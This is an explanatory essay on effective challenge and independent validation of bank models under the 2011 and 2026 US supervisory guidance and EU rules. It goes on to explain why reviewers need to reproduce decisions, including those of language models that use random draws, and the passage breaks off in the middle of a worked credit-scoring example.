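# Effective challenge and reproducibility in the independent review of models

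## What effective challenge is and who carries it out

Effective challenge is the critical analysis of a model by objective, competent people with enough standing to get the model changed. The term comes from American bank supervision. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, what a bond is worth and how much capital to hold against losses. A bank that trusts a bad model can lose a lot of money before anyone notices. Supervisors therefore expect banks to have people other than a model's builders look for its faults, and to act on what those people find.

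Three federal agencies share the supervision of banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve oversees bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that are its members. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and examines state-chartered nonmember banks.

### Models and model risk

For fifteen years banks used the definition of a model in the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into estimates. A model has three components. The input component delivers data and assumptions. In a credit-scoring model, these are an applicant's income, debts and payment history, and the assumption that future borrowers will behave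 like past ones. The processing component transforms the inputs into estimates, in this case through a formula that calculates the probability of default. The reporting component puts the estimates into a form the business can use, such as the score on the loan officer's screen.

A fault in any of these components can ruin the result. The OCC, in *Model Validation* (2000), warned that bad input data can make a model's output useless even when everything else is correct, and that an otherwise sound review may miss the error. It therefore wanted banks to audit the data separately.

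Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions that rest on wrong or misused model output. It can come from error, such as a wrong theory, a programming mistake or an unrepresentative sample. It can also come from misuse, where the model works as designed but people apply it to something it was not designed for. A score developed on salaried borrowers may predict their defaults well and be nearly useless for farmers with seasonal incomes. A bank can extend a model beyond its intended use deliberately, by applying it to a new product, or inadvertently, as its customers change. Misreading a model's report is also misuse, and a reviewer who checks only the code will not find it. The OCC observed in 2000 that decision makers often took a model's risk estimate for the worst case, although there are always plausible scenarios in which the bank loses more.

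Many newer models are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from rules a person wrote. A language model is a learned system that takes in and produces text, with parameters fitted to very large amounts of writing. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, calling tools such as a database search and acting on the results.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and FDIC, narrowed the definitions of "model" and "model risk". A model must now be a "complex" quantitative method, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. In 2011 the agencies had singled out spreadsheets and other home-made applications as particularly prone to model risk. Model risk now covers only adverse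 *financial* consequences, whereas the earlier definition included damage to a bank's reputation.

### From validation to effective challenge

The requirement originally concerned validation, the independent work of testing whether a model performs as intended and where its limits lie. By May 2000 the OCC had seen several banks suffer serious consequences from relying on erroneous price or exposure estimates, or from reading too much into correct ones. Many more had escaped large losses by luck. Its bulletin set out three general procedures: independent review of a model's logic, comparison with other models, and comparison of predictions with later events. Validators were to be "as independent as possible" from the model's builders. If a small bank could not manage full independence, its senior management was to approve the concepts and key assumptions of any model the bank used for pricing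 or for compliance with risk limits.

The OCC was concerned about deliberate manipulation of models as well as honest mistakes. A modest change to a model's assumption about future interest-rate volatility can reduce the bank's reported exposure or raise the reported value of a derivative, and senior managers will rarely notice. A trader or business unit could use such a change to hide a loss or a breach of a risk limit, so the OCC recommended that banks document every change and send it for independent review.

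In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance that replaced the 2000 bulletin (OCC, 2011). Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number on its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). It extended the subject from validation to the whole life of a model, including how a bank builds, uses and governs it, and made effective challenge the guiding principle. The FDIC adopted the same text in 2017. On 17 April 2026 all three agencies replaced it with revised guidance, known as SR 26-2. In the bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its model risk handbook for examiners and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

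The two definitions of effective challenge look alike at first reading. Set side by side, they differ in almost every phrase.

| | Federal Reserve and OCC, 2011 | Federal Reserve, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who challenges | "objective, informed parties" | "objective experts" |
| What they do | "identify model limitations and assumptions" | "evaluate model risk" |
| What results | they "produce appropriate changes" | they "effect appropriate changes" |
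| When | not stated in the definition | "throughout the model lifecycle" |
| What keeps them honest | "incentives" | "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
| What they know | "competence" | "appropriate expertise" |
| What power they have | "influence" | "organizational standing and influence to effect any change" |

Some of the new wording doesn't change the meaning. "Produce" and "effect" mean the same thing, and the phrase about the lifecycle makes explicit what the 2011 guidance spread over several chapters. "Evaluate model risk" is broader than identifying limitations, since the agencies now count a model's exposure, purpose and use as part of its risk. It is also harder for a reader to confirm that a validator has evaluated a model's risk than that they have listed its assumptions, because a risk evaluation can be almost any length.

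The 2026 definition's important change is to replace incentives with independence. In 2011, independence was one of several ways to give reviewers a reason to be candid, along with pay and corporate culture. The difference matters in practice because a reviewer can work in a separate department and still have a bonus that depends on the model going live. The 2026 definition keeps the separation, but only as much as objectivity requires. The new text still mentions incentives elsewhere, as an example of a conflict of interest between reporting lines, but it omits the earlier passages on how to pay reviewers.

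### Incentives, competence and influence

An invented case shows why a review needs all three. Suppose a bank's credit-card division has a new model that sets customers' borrowing limits too high. The model uses the balance a customer owes today, but customers in trouble tend to draw on their unused credit shortly before they default, so the bank's eventual loss will be larger than that balance suggests.

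An analyst in a bank's card division whose bonus rises with card lending has the skill to find the flaw in a model that sets credit limits too high, but no reason to look for it. If the model set limits too low, the same analyst would probably find the problem within a week. The Federal Reserve and OCC described this pattern in 2011 when they discussed challenge from a model's users. Users push back weakly when a model barely affects their results. They concentrate on the parts that affect their own measured performance or pay, and they seldom dispute an answer that favours them. They may even conclude that model risk is low simply because the model's decisions look profitable. The agencies recommended separating review from development, tying validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their validations, and building a culture in which people expect questions.

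A good statistician in a separate risk department, on a fixed salary, can still fail to challenge a credit card model effectively if they have never worked with credit cards. This reviewer might pass the model after confirming that it fits data its developers had set aside. But if the data record only today's balances, the statistics cannot show how customers behave before default. The 2011 guidance therefore called for familiarity with the line of business as well as technical skill. It also described the developer as an important source of information, but one that cannot be the only source. Incompetent reviews usually fail because the reviewer cannot form an independent view and ends up repeating the developer's.

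A third reviewer has the right incentives, knows the card business, and finds the flaw. The reviewer sends a clear report to the head of the card division, who files it for next year's rebuild, and the limits stay the same. The analysis is correct, but it is not effective challenge by either definition because nothing changes. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate findings, and to report to someone senior enough to get problems fixed. They also wanted risk-control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use. They proposed a test that an outsider can apply, which is whether there is a record of cases where the bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of a validation.

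### The three parts of validation

Both the 2011 and the 2026 guidance divide validation into an evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring, and outcomes analysis. These parts detect different faults, so a model can pass one and fail another.

**Conceptual soundness** concerns the model's design. The validator reads the documentation, asks why the developers chose these variables and this data, and compares the approach with alternatives. Much of the work is experimental. In sensitivity analysis, the validator changes an input slightly and checks how much the output changes. If a 1 percent rise in a customer's income doubles the borrowing limit, the model is unstable. Changing several inputs together can expose unintended interactions, and entering extreme values shows where the model stops working. In the invented card case, a competent validator would ask at this stage how the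 balance on the day of scoring relates to the balance on the day of default.

In 2026, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies acknowledged that for some models, it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or comparisons with other models than to evaluate the model's theoretical construction. An interpretability measure estimates how much each input contributed to an output. These alternatives suit learned systems, which often lack the kind of theory that underlies a bond-pricing formula. They describe how a model has behaved on the cases someone tried, but they don't show why it should work, as an examination of its theory can.

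**Ongoing monitoring** starts when the bank first uses the model for real business. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC said it includes process verification, which means checking that the data feeds are still accurate and complete, that only approved people can alter the code, and that the system logs every alteration. It also includes benchmarking, which means comparing the model's inputs and outputs with those of an alternative. The bank should investigate any gap between the two, though the fault may lie in the benchmark. Close agreement is a good sign, but the agencies told banks to treat it with caution, presumably because two models can share a mistake.

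Staff who use a model also produce evidence about it when they overrule it. A loan officer who approves an applicant the model rejected has recorded a disagreement, and the bank can later see which decision was right. The 2011 guidance called for banks to track these overrides, and described a high override rate, or overrides that consistently outperformed the model, as a sign that the model needed rebuilding. The monitoring passage of the 2026 guidance mentions neither overrides nor process verification. It also drops the expectation that a bank review every model at least once a year and leaves the frequency to the bank.

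**Outcomes analysis** compares the model's output with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which the validator compares forecasts with actual results over a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Trading desks do this with value-at-risk, a loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days. If that share is 1 percent, a bank should see about 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 such days in a year of 250 trading days. Four would be unremarkable, but ten would be strong evidence against the model, because if the model were correct and the days independent, a year with ten or more would occur less than once in a thousand years. The agencies also told banks to look for clusters, because three such days in a single week suggest that the model reacts too slowly when markets turn, even if the total for the year looks fine.

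According to the 2011 guidance, back-testing evaluates a model over many forecasts and can't show whether any single forecast was right. It is also slow when the model forecasts far ahead. A validator can't wait thirty years to find out whether a model of losses on thirty-year mortgages is accurate, so the agencies asked for early-warning measures over shorter periods to supplement back-testing, not replace it.

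The 2011 and 2026 guidance differ on what should follow a bad result. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC said that a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them, and that it should reject a model whose faults could not be repaired. In the milder 2026 wording, adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted". The 2026 guidance also allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, provided the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on its use. The 2011 guidance also allowed for incomplete validation, but the example it gave of a reason was a shortage of data.

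### Three lines of defence

Banks commonly divide the people who deal with risk into three lines of defence. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), the handbook for examiners that the agency withdrew in April 2026, applied this scheme to models.

The first line consists of the business units that take the risk. It usually includes a model's owner and, in the simplest arrangement, its developers. Developers choose the method and the data, test the model before anyone relies on it, and write documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works. The owner is responsible for how the model performs and how people use it, and must ensure that it is validated and that the validators get the information they need.

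Validators belong to the second line, independent risk management. They check the model's inputs and outputs, repeat or dispute the first line's tests, and tell senior management and the board when they disagree with the business about a risk. Access to the board matters most in cases like the one above, where the head of a division would rather wait a year. The handbook treated effective challenge as a synonym for "credible challenge", a broader term in bank governance, and expected directors to provide effective challenge themselves when necessary.

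Internal audit is the third line. Auditors check whether an institution's controls work, so they examine both developers and validators, but they don't redo the validation. Under the 2011 guidance, they checked whether validations happened on time and whether the bank's inventory of models was complete. They also judged whether the validators had the objectivity, competence and standing to report bad news. Auditors who had helped to validate models were not to take part in assessing the overall framework. In 2000, the OCC had also given auditors the task of verifying that no model entered production without the validation unit's formal approval.

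Banks do not always fully separate development from validation. At a small bank, one manager may oversee both. The OCC's handbook called for extra controls in that case, such as sending disagreements to a management committee for a vote in which that manager does not take part. Developers may also do part of the validation, since they often know best how to test what they built. The 2011 guidance permitted this if an independent party then reviewed the work critically and did some further testing.

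The 2026 guidance keeps the roles but drops the scheme. It calls for clear responsibilities and attention to conflicts of interest, and it describes internal audit's work only for banks where audit is part of model risk management.

### The legal force of the 2026 guidance

The revised guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for not complying with it. The 2011 guidance was not binding either. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that the 2011 guidance never said so, and that its repeated references to "supervisory expectations" left banks unsure what would happen if they departed from it.

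The 2026 guidance is also narrower in scope. The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter applied to every banking organisation the agency supervised, with allowance for size and complexity. The agencies expect the 2026 guidance to be most relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets, and to smaller ones only if their models are unusually numerous or complex or their business goes beyond ordinary community banking. The OCC (2025) had already told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. The 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, though the OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a separate framework for banks' use of AI.

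A footnote still allows supervisors to act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a joint rule with the FDIC, announced a narrower meaning of that phrase in August. A practice now qualifies only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation *and* has materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or is likely to do so or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. In 2000, the OCC had warned banks that using unvalidated models to manage risk was itself potentially unsafe and unsound. Under the new rule, supervisors probably could not act on this ground against a bank with weak validators if its models have so far been accurate.

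Short of enforcement, examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", which obliges a bank to take corrective action, if they could reasonably expect material financial harm or if the bank has broken a banking law. Anything less is an observation, which the bank may decline to act on. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) cautions banks against overestimating this freedom. Examiners can still use observations to support a bank's ratings, state supervisors have not changed their approach, and the OCC's heightened standards for larger banks remain in place. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, which it can revise more easily than a rule.

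Practitioners have commented most on SR 26-2's sentence about independence, in which the agencies wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Sullivan & Cromwell read the new text as giving banks considerable discretion, and say it may also vindicate those that had already fitted their programmes to their own risks. *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, from the industry association ProSight, concludes that a bank can defend the use of outside validators if they have the expertise and authority to challenge its developers. This is sensible, because a separate department that fills in templates protects a bank less than two capable reviewers who work close to the developers.

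RiskTemplate (2026), a blog for risk practitioners, accepts that rigour matters more than reporting lines but calls the sentence an invitation to weaken structures that took banks ten years to build. It advises banks whose validators report to the chief risk officer, independently of the model owners, to keep that arrangement and use the new freedom on simple, low-risk models. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee made a related complaint, asking regulators to scrap the policies that make supervisory criticism harder to issue. The request concerned AI-related risks in general, not validators, but those policies also determine what an examiner can do about a weak validation team.

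The idea in this sentence is older than both sides make it sound. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC had already written that independence is not an end in itself and that "it should be judged by actions and outcomes". The material around that principle is now gone: the expectation that validators have no stake in whether a model passes, the advice on their pay, their explicit authority to take findings higher, and the annual review. The critics have the stronger argument on this, because reporting lines are easier to inspect than rigour. An examiner can read an organisation chart in a few minutes, but judging whether a review was rigorous means going through the validator's work to find out whether the tests support the conclusions.

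## Why a challenge depends on reproducing the decision

Checking a validator's work usually means running the model again. A sensitivity analysis compares two runs that differ in one input. Reviewers can investigate a complaint that the model mishandled a particular customer only if they can still obtain the model's output for that customer. If the same customer gets a different result each time, for reasons nobody recorded, reviewers can conclude little from these checks.

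A decision can be written as

D = f(x, w, c, u)

Here D is the output, such as an approval or a credit limit, and f is the procedure that produces it. The inputs x are facts like the applicant's income and debts. The parameters w are numbers fitted to data, such as the weight on income. The execution conditions c are the hardware, software, numerical precision and batching (how many requests the computer processes together). Some systems also use random draws u to choose among possible outputs. A conventional credit score has no u, and c rarely changes it by more than a rounding error, so bank validators have mostly worried about x and w. With a language model, x, w, c and u can all affect the output.

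If f and all four terms stay the same, so does D. Each test below holds some of them fixed and changes others, and a reviewer can't hold a term fixed if nobody recorded it.

### The steps of a challenge

Suppose the invented card model from the previous section, which uses only today's balance, gave a customer a $9,000 limit. A reviewer thinks this is too high.

The reviewer first has to establish what they are criticising by reproducing the $9,000 from the recorded terms. If the model now produces $7,000, someone may have corrected the customer's income, or the bank may have refitted the weights. Either way, the developer can reply that the model no longer behaves that way. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) describes an experiment on credit data published by the scoring company FICO, in which a routine refresh of a model moved one applicant's score by only 0.0092, enough to cross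 the approval threshold. An auditor who has only the refreshed model can't reproduce the original denial, and the new model's explanation doesn't account for it.

The reviewer then looks for the part that caused the result by changing one part at a time and holding the rest fixed. This can fail when two causes are each sufficient. If a bank rejects anyone with a low income or a missed payment, and an applicant has both, correcting either one alone leaves the rejection in place, so the reviewer has to try combinations of changes. Ten suspect inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is a small job if each takes one run.

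A customer who complains that a wrong entry on her file cost her the loan is asking what would have happened if the entry had been correct. To answer her, the reviewer corrects x and keeps f, w, c and u as they were. If u also changes, a different result might come from the correction or from chance.

A reviewer and a developer can settle disagreements more easily if both can run the same case and get the same answer. They may still dispute whether $9,000 is a sensible limit, but they can agree that the model produces it. If they can't reproduce each other's results, each can attribute the other's to a difference in setup. The developer probably wins these arguments more often, because they know the system better.

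Finally, the reviewer has to confirm that a repair worked. This time w or f changes and everything else stays the same. The old version must still run, or nobody can show that the fault was there before the repair and absent after it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended a version of this test, called parallel outcomes analysis, in which the bank compares forecasts from both the original and the adjusted model with what happened. If the adjusted model does no better, it probably needs further changes before it replaces the original.

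### One changed input in a system that uses random draws

Suppose a system uses random draws in deciding whether to approve loan applicants. One applicant has spent four years in her current job, and the system approves her in 90% of runs. A reviewer changes the four years to one year and nothing else. The system now approves her in 80% of runs, so the change has doubled her chance of rejection. The reviewer doesn't know these percentages and has to discover the effect by running the system.

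The obvious test is to run each version once and see whether the verdicts differ. They will differ with probability

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

If the change had no effect, and both versions had a 90% approval rate, they would still differ with probability

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

A difference is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely when the input matters as when it doesn't. The direction of the difference is slightly more informative, since an approval followed by a rejection has a probability of 18% when the input matters and 9% when it doesn't. But this evidence is too weak to justify accusing a developer of anything. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, make the same objection to the common practice of asking a language model a question, altering the question and asking again. Each answer is a single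 sample from the answers the model might have given, so the reviewer needs repeated samples for both versions of the question.

How many runs does the loan example need? The usual standard is a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of a false alarm when the input has no effect, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of runs of each version:

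n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 199

The 0.85 is the average of the two approval rates. The reviewer therefore needs 398 runs across both versions to test one change to one applicant's file. If the true gap were 5 percentage points instead of 10, with approval falling from 90% to 85%, the reviewer would need about 686 runs of each version.

If a system is deterministic, a reviewer can test the effect of changing one input with a single pair of runs that are otherwise identical. If the verdicts differ, the changed input caused the difference. If they agree, that change does not affect that applicant's verdict.

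### Recording the random draws

A reviewer can recover much of this advantage if the system records its draws. Suppose the system draws a number between 0 and 1 and approves the applicant if the number is below her approval probability, and the reviewer gives both versions of the application the same draw. The four-year version passes if the draw is below 0.9 and the one-year version if it is below 0.8, so the verdicts differ only when the draw falls between 0.8 and 0.9, which happens 10% of the time. If the job history had no effect, the verdicts would never differ. One differing pair is now enough to prove that it has an effect, and 16 pairs give the reviewer a better than 80% chance of finding one, since 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81.

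Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) used this technique to compare models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. In their experiments with the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, sharing the draws cut the number of samples needed to reach the same conclusions by up to 75%. The saving is similar in the loan example, where the variance of the difference within a pair falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so a reviewer measuring the size of the gap needs 64% fewer pairs for the same precision. Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect savings when the two models are sufficiently similar, such as two fine-tuned versions of one original. A reviewer checking a repair makes the same kind of comparison.

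Recorded draws matter even more for determining what the system would have decided with different inputs. Suppose it rejected an applicant with one year in her job, and she asks whether it would have approved her with four. A fresh run with four years would approve her 90% of the time, but that is not strong evidence that her job history caused the rejection, because a fresh run of her unchanged application would approve her 80% of the time. Since she was rejected, her draw was 0.8 or higher, and four years would have helped only if the draw was below 0.9. That is true of half the applicants in her position, and the recorded draw shows whether she is one of them.

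The figure of one half depends on how the system uses its draws, and other mechanisms with the same two approval rates could make it anything from half to all. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about language models, which write text in small units called tokens and typically make a random choice at each one. The probabilities alone don't determine what the model would have written otherwise, so a reviewer also needs the mechanism that makes the choices and the draws it used.

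In one illustration by Chatzi and colleagues, a model generates text that gives blue as its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and the model continues with new draws, the text continues with thanks to the user for asking. With the original draws, it continues that purple is the colour of lavender. Reusing the random seed, the number from which a program generates all its draws, is not enough, because the model restarts partway through the text and the draws line up with the wrong tokens. They instead save the state of the random number generator at every token, which takes little memory. The saved states do not help if w or c has since changed.

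### Exact output, verdict and distribution

"Reproducible" can mean three things. *Exact reproduction* gives the same output in every detail, such as the same score to the last digit or the same text word for word. *The same verdict* means the model approves or rejects the applicant as before, though the score or wording may differ. *The same distribution of verdicts* means the model approves the applicant as often as before over repeated runs, though the verdict may differ in any single run.

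A system can have one of these properties without the others. One of Han's measures of reproducibility is whether a system's most common verdict on a case is the same today as it was originally. In the loan example, approval is the most common verdict whether the approval rate is 90% or 80%. A system that drifted from 90% to 80% on 1,000 similar applicants would get a perfect score on this measure while rejecting about 100 more of them. If a bank fixes the random seed, every decision reproduces exactly, including the rejection of an applicant whom the system would have approved with nine out of ten other seeds.

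| Step | Held fixed | Changed | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix what is under criticism | f, x, w, c, u | Nothing | The same verdict, or exact reproduction if the criticism concerns a score or a stated reason |
| Find the cause | Everything except the suspect part | One part or combination at a time | The same verdict from the unchanged system, or exact reproduction to compare intermediate values |
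| Show what would have happened otherwise | f, w, c, u | x | The same verdict from the unchanged inputs for one past decision, or the same distribution for an applicant's chances |
| Settle a disagreement | f, x, w, c, u | Who runs the system | The same verdict for one decision, or the same distribution for a rate |
| Confirm a repair | x, c, u | w or f | The original fault from the old version, at its original rate if the system is random |

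Without u, the reviewer has only the distribution, and the later steps require many runs. Two honest people who each run the 90% system once on the same application will get different verdicts 18% of the time. Repairs are even harder to check. Suppose the system wrongly rejects a good applicant in 20% of runs, and the developer claims to have fixed the fault. If the developer changed nothing, a single run will still approve the applicant 80% of the time, and the repair will appear to have worked. The reviewer would need 14 approvals in a row to bring the chance of being fooled below 5%, since 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044.

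### American guidance and European rules

Neither the 2011 nor the 2026 American guidance uses the words "reproduce" or "replicate", but the 2011 text implies much of what they mean. Process verification, which includes change control, covers the inputs and the code. The Federal Reserve and OCC also wanted developers to explain the mathematical specification and numerical techniques in detail, which would help an outsider rebuild f. A bank that did all this would have most of what it needed to reproduce a decision, provided it also kept the inputs to that decision and the version of the model that made it. The guidance doesn't explicitly require banks to keep either.

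Even the implication is weak in the 2026 text, which no longer includes process verification or change control. On documentation, the Federal Reserve and OCC now mention continuity of operations and the tracking of recommendations, but they no longer ask that the documents allow someone unfamiliar with a model to understand it.

European law explicitly requires reproducibility for one class of models. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank can use its own ratings of borrowers, with its supervisor's permission, to calculate how much capital it must hold. Since a favorable rating saves the bank money, supervisors want to be able to check it. Directive 2006/48/EC, in the part headed *Minimum requirements for IRB Approach*, required documentation that would allow third parties "to replicate grade and pool assignments" and to judge whether they were appropriate. A grade is a category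 of risk, and a pool is a group of similar loans. For loans to companies, banks also had to record the date of each rating, who was responsible for it, and the key data and methodology behind it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013) carried over the replication requirement in almost identical words. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *IRB approach*, part of the global standard that national capital rules draw on, also lists internal audit and supervisors among the third parties who should be able to replicate a rating.

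The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/439* (2022) turns this into a list of checks for supervisors. The documentation must refer to the computer code and tools in a way "allowing a third party to reproduce the final results". The bank must confirm that the model in production is the one it documented, and must keep a register of all versions from at least the last three years. Supervisors may also repeat the bank's estimates using the bank's data.

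These rules cover fewer models than the American guidance, which applies well beyond capital calculations. They are also weaker for purchased models, because the vendor may be the third party that can reproduce the results, and possibly the only one. Still, a European supervisor who can't reproduce a borrower's grade can cite a rule, while an American examiner would have to argue from general principles in non-binding guidance.

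### Objections to the argument

A reproducible decision can still be wrong. A system that rejects everyone, for example, is perfectly reproducible. Han found a less extreme case in tests on real credit applications, where a system was perfectly reproducible but no longer distinguished between applicants. A bank that rewards its developers for reproducibility alone may get systems like this. Reproducibility isn't enough, but it still matters when a reviewer challenges a system. A reviewer who suspects that a system ignores its inputs will want to change them and run it again, and a clear result depends on knowing how much the output varies when nothing changes.

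A validator can back-test a model from stored aggregates and discover that it is bad without running anything. A good deal of validation is therefore still possible when individual decisions can't be reproduced, but back-testing covers only part of a challenge. After a bad back-test, the 2011 guidance told banks to find out whether the model had left out an important factor, had some other error in its specification, or was sound and the result was due to chance. Telling these apart usually requires altering the model and running it again. Back-testing also misses wrongful rejections, since a bank that turns an applicant down seldom learns whether she would have repaid.

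The hardest objection to requiring reproducibility is that it holds models to a higher standard than people. Banks have always reviewed the decisions of human underwriters, and those decisions are open to challenge even though they are not reproducible. An underwriter who sees the same file again may remember it or may have changed her mind.

The European rules treat ratings that involve human judgement differently from automatic ones. The European Commission explains that retail loans are usually rated automatically, and that the correctness of these ratings depends on implementing the rating system properly. Ratings of larger borrowers typically involve human judgement, and the people who make loans are inclined to rate borrowers generously in order to lend more. Someone independent of the lending, whose pay does not depend on it, must therefore approve these ratings and any override of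 an automatic rating. Banks must also track how loans with overridden ratings perform, separately for each member of staff who makes overrides, and where possible calculate how much human judgement adds to the accuracy of the ratings.

Decisions made by people should be reproducible too. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires rating criteria detailed enough for different staff to give similar borrowers the same grade, across departments and locations. This is like requiring a model to give the same result when it is run again. The Committee also observes that mechanical ratings can avoid some of the idiosyncratic errors of human judgement, but that they introduce other errors because they use only part of the available information.

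So the objection is right that review is possible without reproduction. But it requires a second person for each rating and years of records on each member of staff, and it still can't show an applicant what would have happened if her file had been correct. It also suits people better than software. One underwriter's bad habit affects only her own cases, while a flaw in a model can affect every case the bank decides. A record of past performance is also useful only while the same decision-maker is in place. A bank knows when it has replaced an underwriter, but if a supplier changes a model and keeps the product name, the bank may keep relying on the old model's record.

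## How reviewers re-derive the output of a conventional model

A reviewer can reproduce a past decision by re-running the same system on the same inputs, or re-derive the result by applying their own implementation of the documented method to the recorded inputs. Re-running is quicker, but it repeats any mistake in the code. If a programmer typed a plus sign where the documentation has a minus, the old code will give the same wrong answer every time. A reviewer who works from the documentation will get a different answer and look for the cause.

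Reviewers can re-derive the output of a conventional model because a person can write down the whole method, which for a credit score may be one line of arithmetic.

### Who does the work

Re-deriving a whole model is the validator's job, and bank staff usually call it replication. The validator rebuilds the model from its documentation and compares the two versions on many cases.

Internal auditors have a narrower task. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that internal audit's role "is not to duplicate model risk management activities". In 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other agencies softened this slightly, writing that audit "would generally not duplicate" development or validation. The Institute of Internal Auditors' practice guide *Auditing Model Risk Management* likewise says that auditors are not accountable for performing or repeating any model risk activity.

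Under the 2011 guidance, auditors were expected to verify records of model use, assess the reliability of the data, and test whether the bank follows its own procedures for updating models. Recomputing decisions wasn't part of the guidance, but recomputing a small sample is a good way to test all three at once. An auditor who tries to re-derive a few dozen past decisions soon finds out whether the bank kept the inputs, whether the production formula matches the documented one, and whether someone changed a parameter without logging it.

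A validator who traces a mismatch to a wrong coefficient therefore asks how far it distorted the model's results, while an auditor asks how the coefficient got past the bank's change controls and why the validator missed it. The OCC's withdrawn handbook described this part of the auditors' job as testing the validation that independent risk management had conducted.

Auditors need some modelling skill to re-derive a model's output. The IIA recommends giving the validation part of an audit to experienced staff who know both the business and the models, and hiring outside experts if the bank has none. Someone inside the bank must still understand the subject well enough to evaluate the experts' work.

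EU Regulation 575/2013 requires internal audit or a comparable independent unit to review a bank's rating systems, including its estimates of default probabilities, at least once a year. The European Commission interprets this with some flexibility for banks with many rating systems. Supervisors check that auditors use the annual review to decide which areas need more thorough work that year, and that they concentrate on the riskiest. Auditors therefore don't have to re-derive every model in an annual review, although the European replication rules should make it possible.

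External auditors, who check companies' financial statements, have standard names for these techniques. The international audit evidence standard, ISA 500, defines them in nearly the same way as AS 1105, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditors of companies listed in the United States. *Recalculation* means checking the mathematical accuracy of documents or records, for example by working out an applicant's credit score again. *Reperformance* means independently carrying out a procedure or control that the company's staff originally carried out, such as a clerk's comparison of the applicant's stated income with her payslip.

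Both standards also direct auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information the company produced before relying on it. A reviewer who takes the inputs from the model's log has skipped this test.

### The procedure

Re-derivation has eight steps.

1. Draw a random sample from a complete list of past decisions, including approvals as well as refusals. A sample of customer complaints would contain very few wrongful approvals.
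2. Retrieve the inputs as they stood on the day of each decision, both from the model's log and from the systems where the data originated.
3. Obtain the specification in force on that day. It should give the formula, the parameters, the definition of each input, and the rules for rounding and missing values.
4. Write an independent implementation from the specification without consulting the production code.
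5. Compute the output for each sampled decision.
6. Compare it with the recorded output, using a tolerance fixed in advance.
7. Trace each difference to the data, the code, the parameters or a human override.
8. Report the matches, the differences and their causes, and any decisions that nobody could re-derive. The last group should count as failures, or a bank could improve its results by losing files.

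The second step often takes the longest, because a model's inputs may not be the figures a customer supplied. According to the IIA, when raw data is incomplete, developers may fill gaps by duplicating existing data or applying simple rules to it, use a closely correlated measure as a proxy, or take another model's output as an input. A reviewer who finds a blank in the original application and a number in the model's log needs to know which rule produced the number.

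Definitions cause trouble in the third step. If a formula uses "missed payments", the reviewer needs to know whether it covers the past year or the past two, and whether a payment three days late counts as missed. If the documentation doesn't say, the reviewer has to ask the developer and may adopt the developer's mistakes. The OCC's handbook warned that developers and validators have very similar skills and tend to consult each other informally, which can compromise their independence. It's safer to put such questions in writing, since each one also identifies a gap in the documentation.

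### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The total, z, is the log-odds of default:

z = −2.0 + 1.5 × utilisation + 0.4 × missed payments − 0.05 × years at address

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Utilisation is the share of an applicant's existing credit limit that she is using. The bank refuses anyone whose default probability p is above 0.35.

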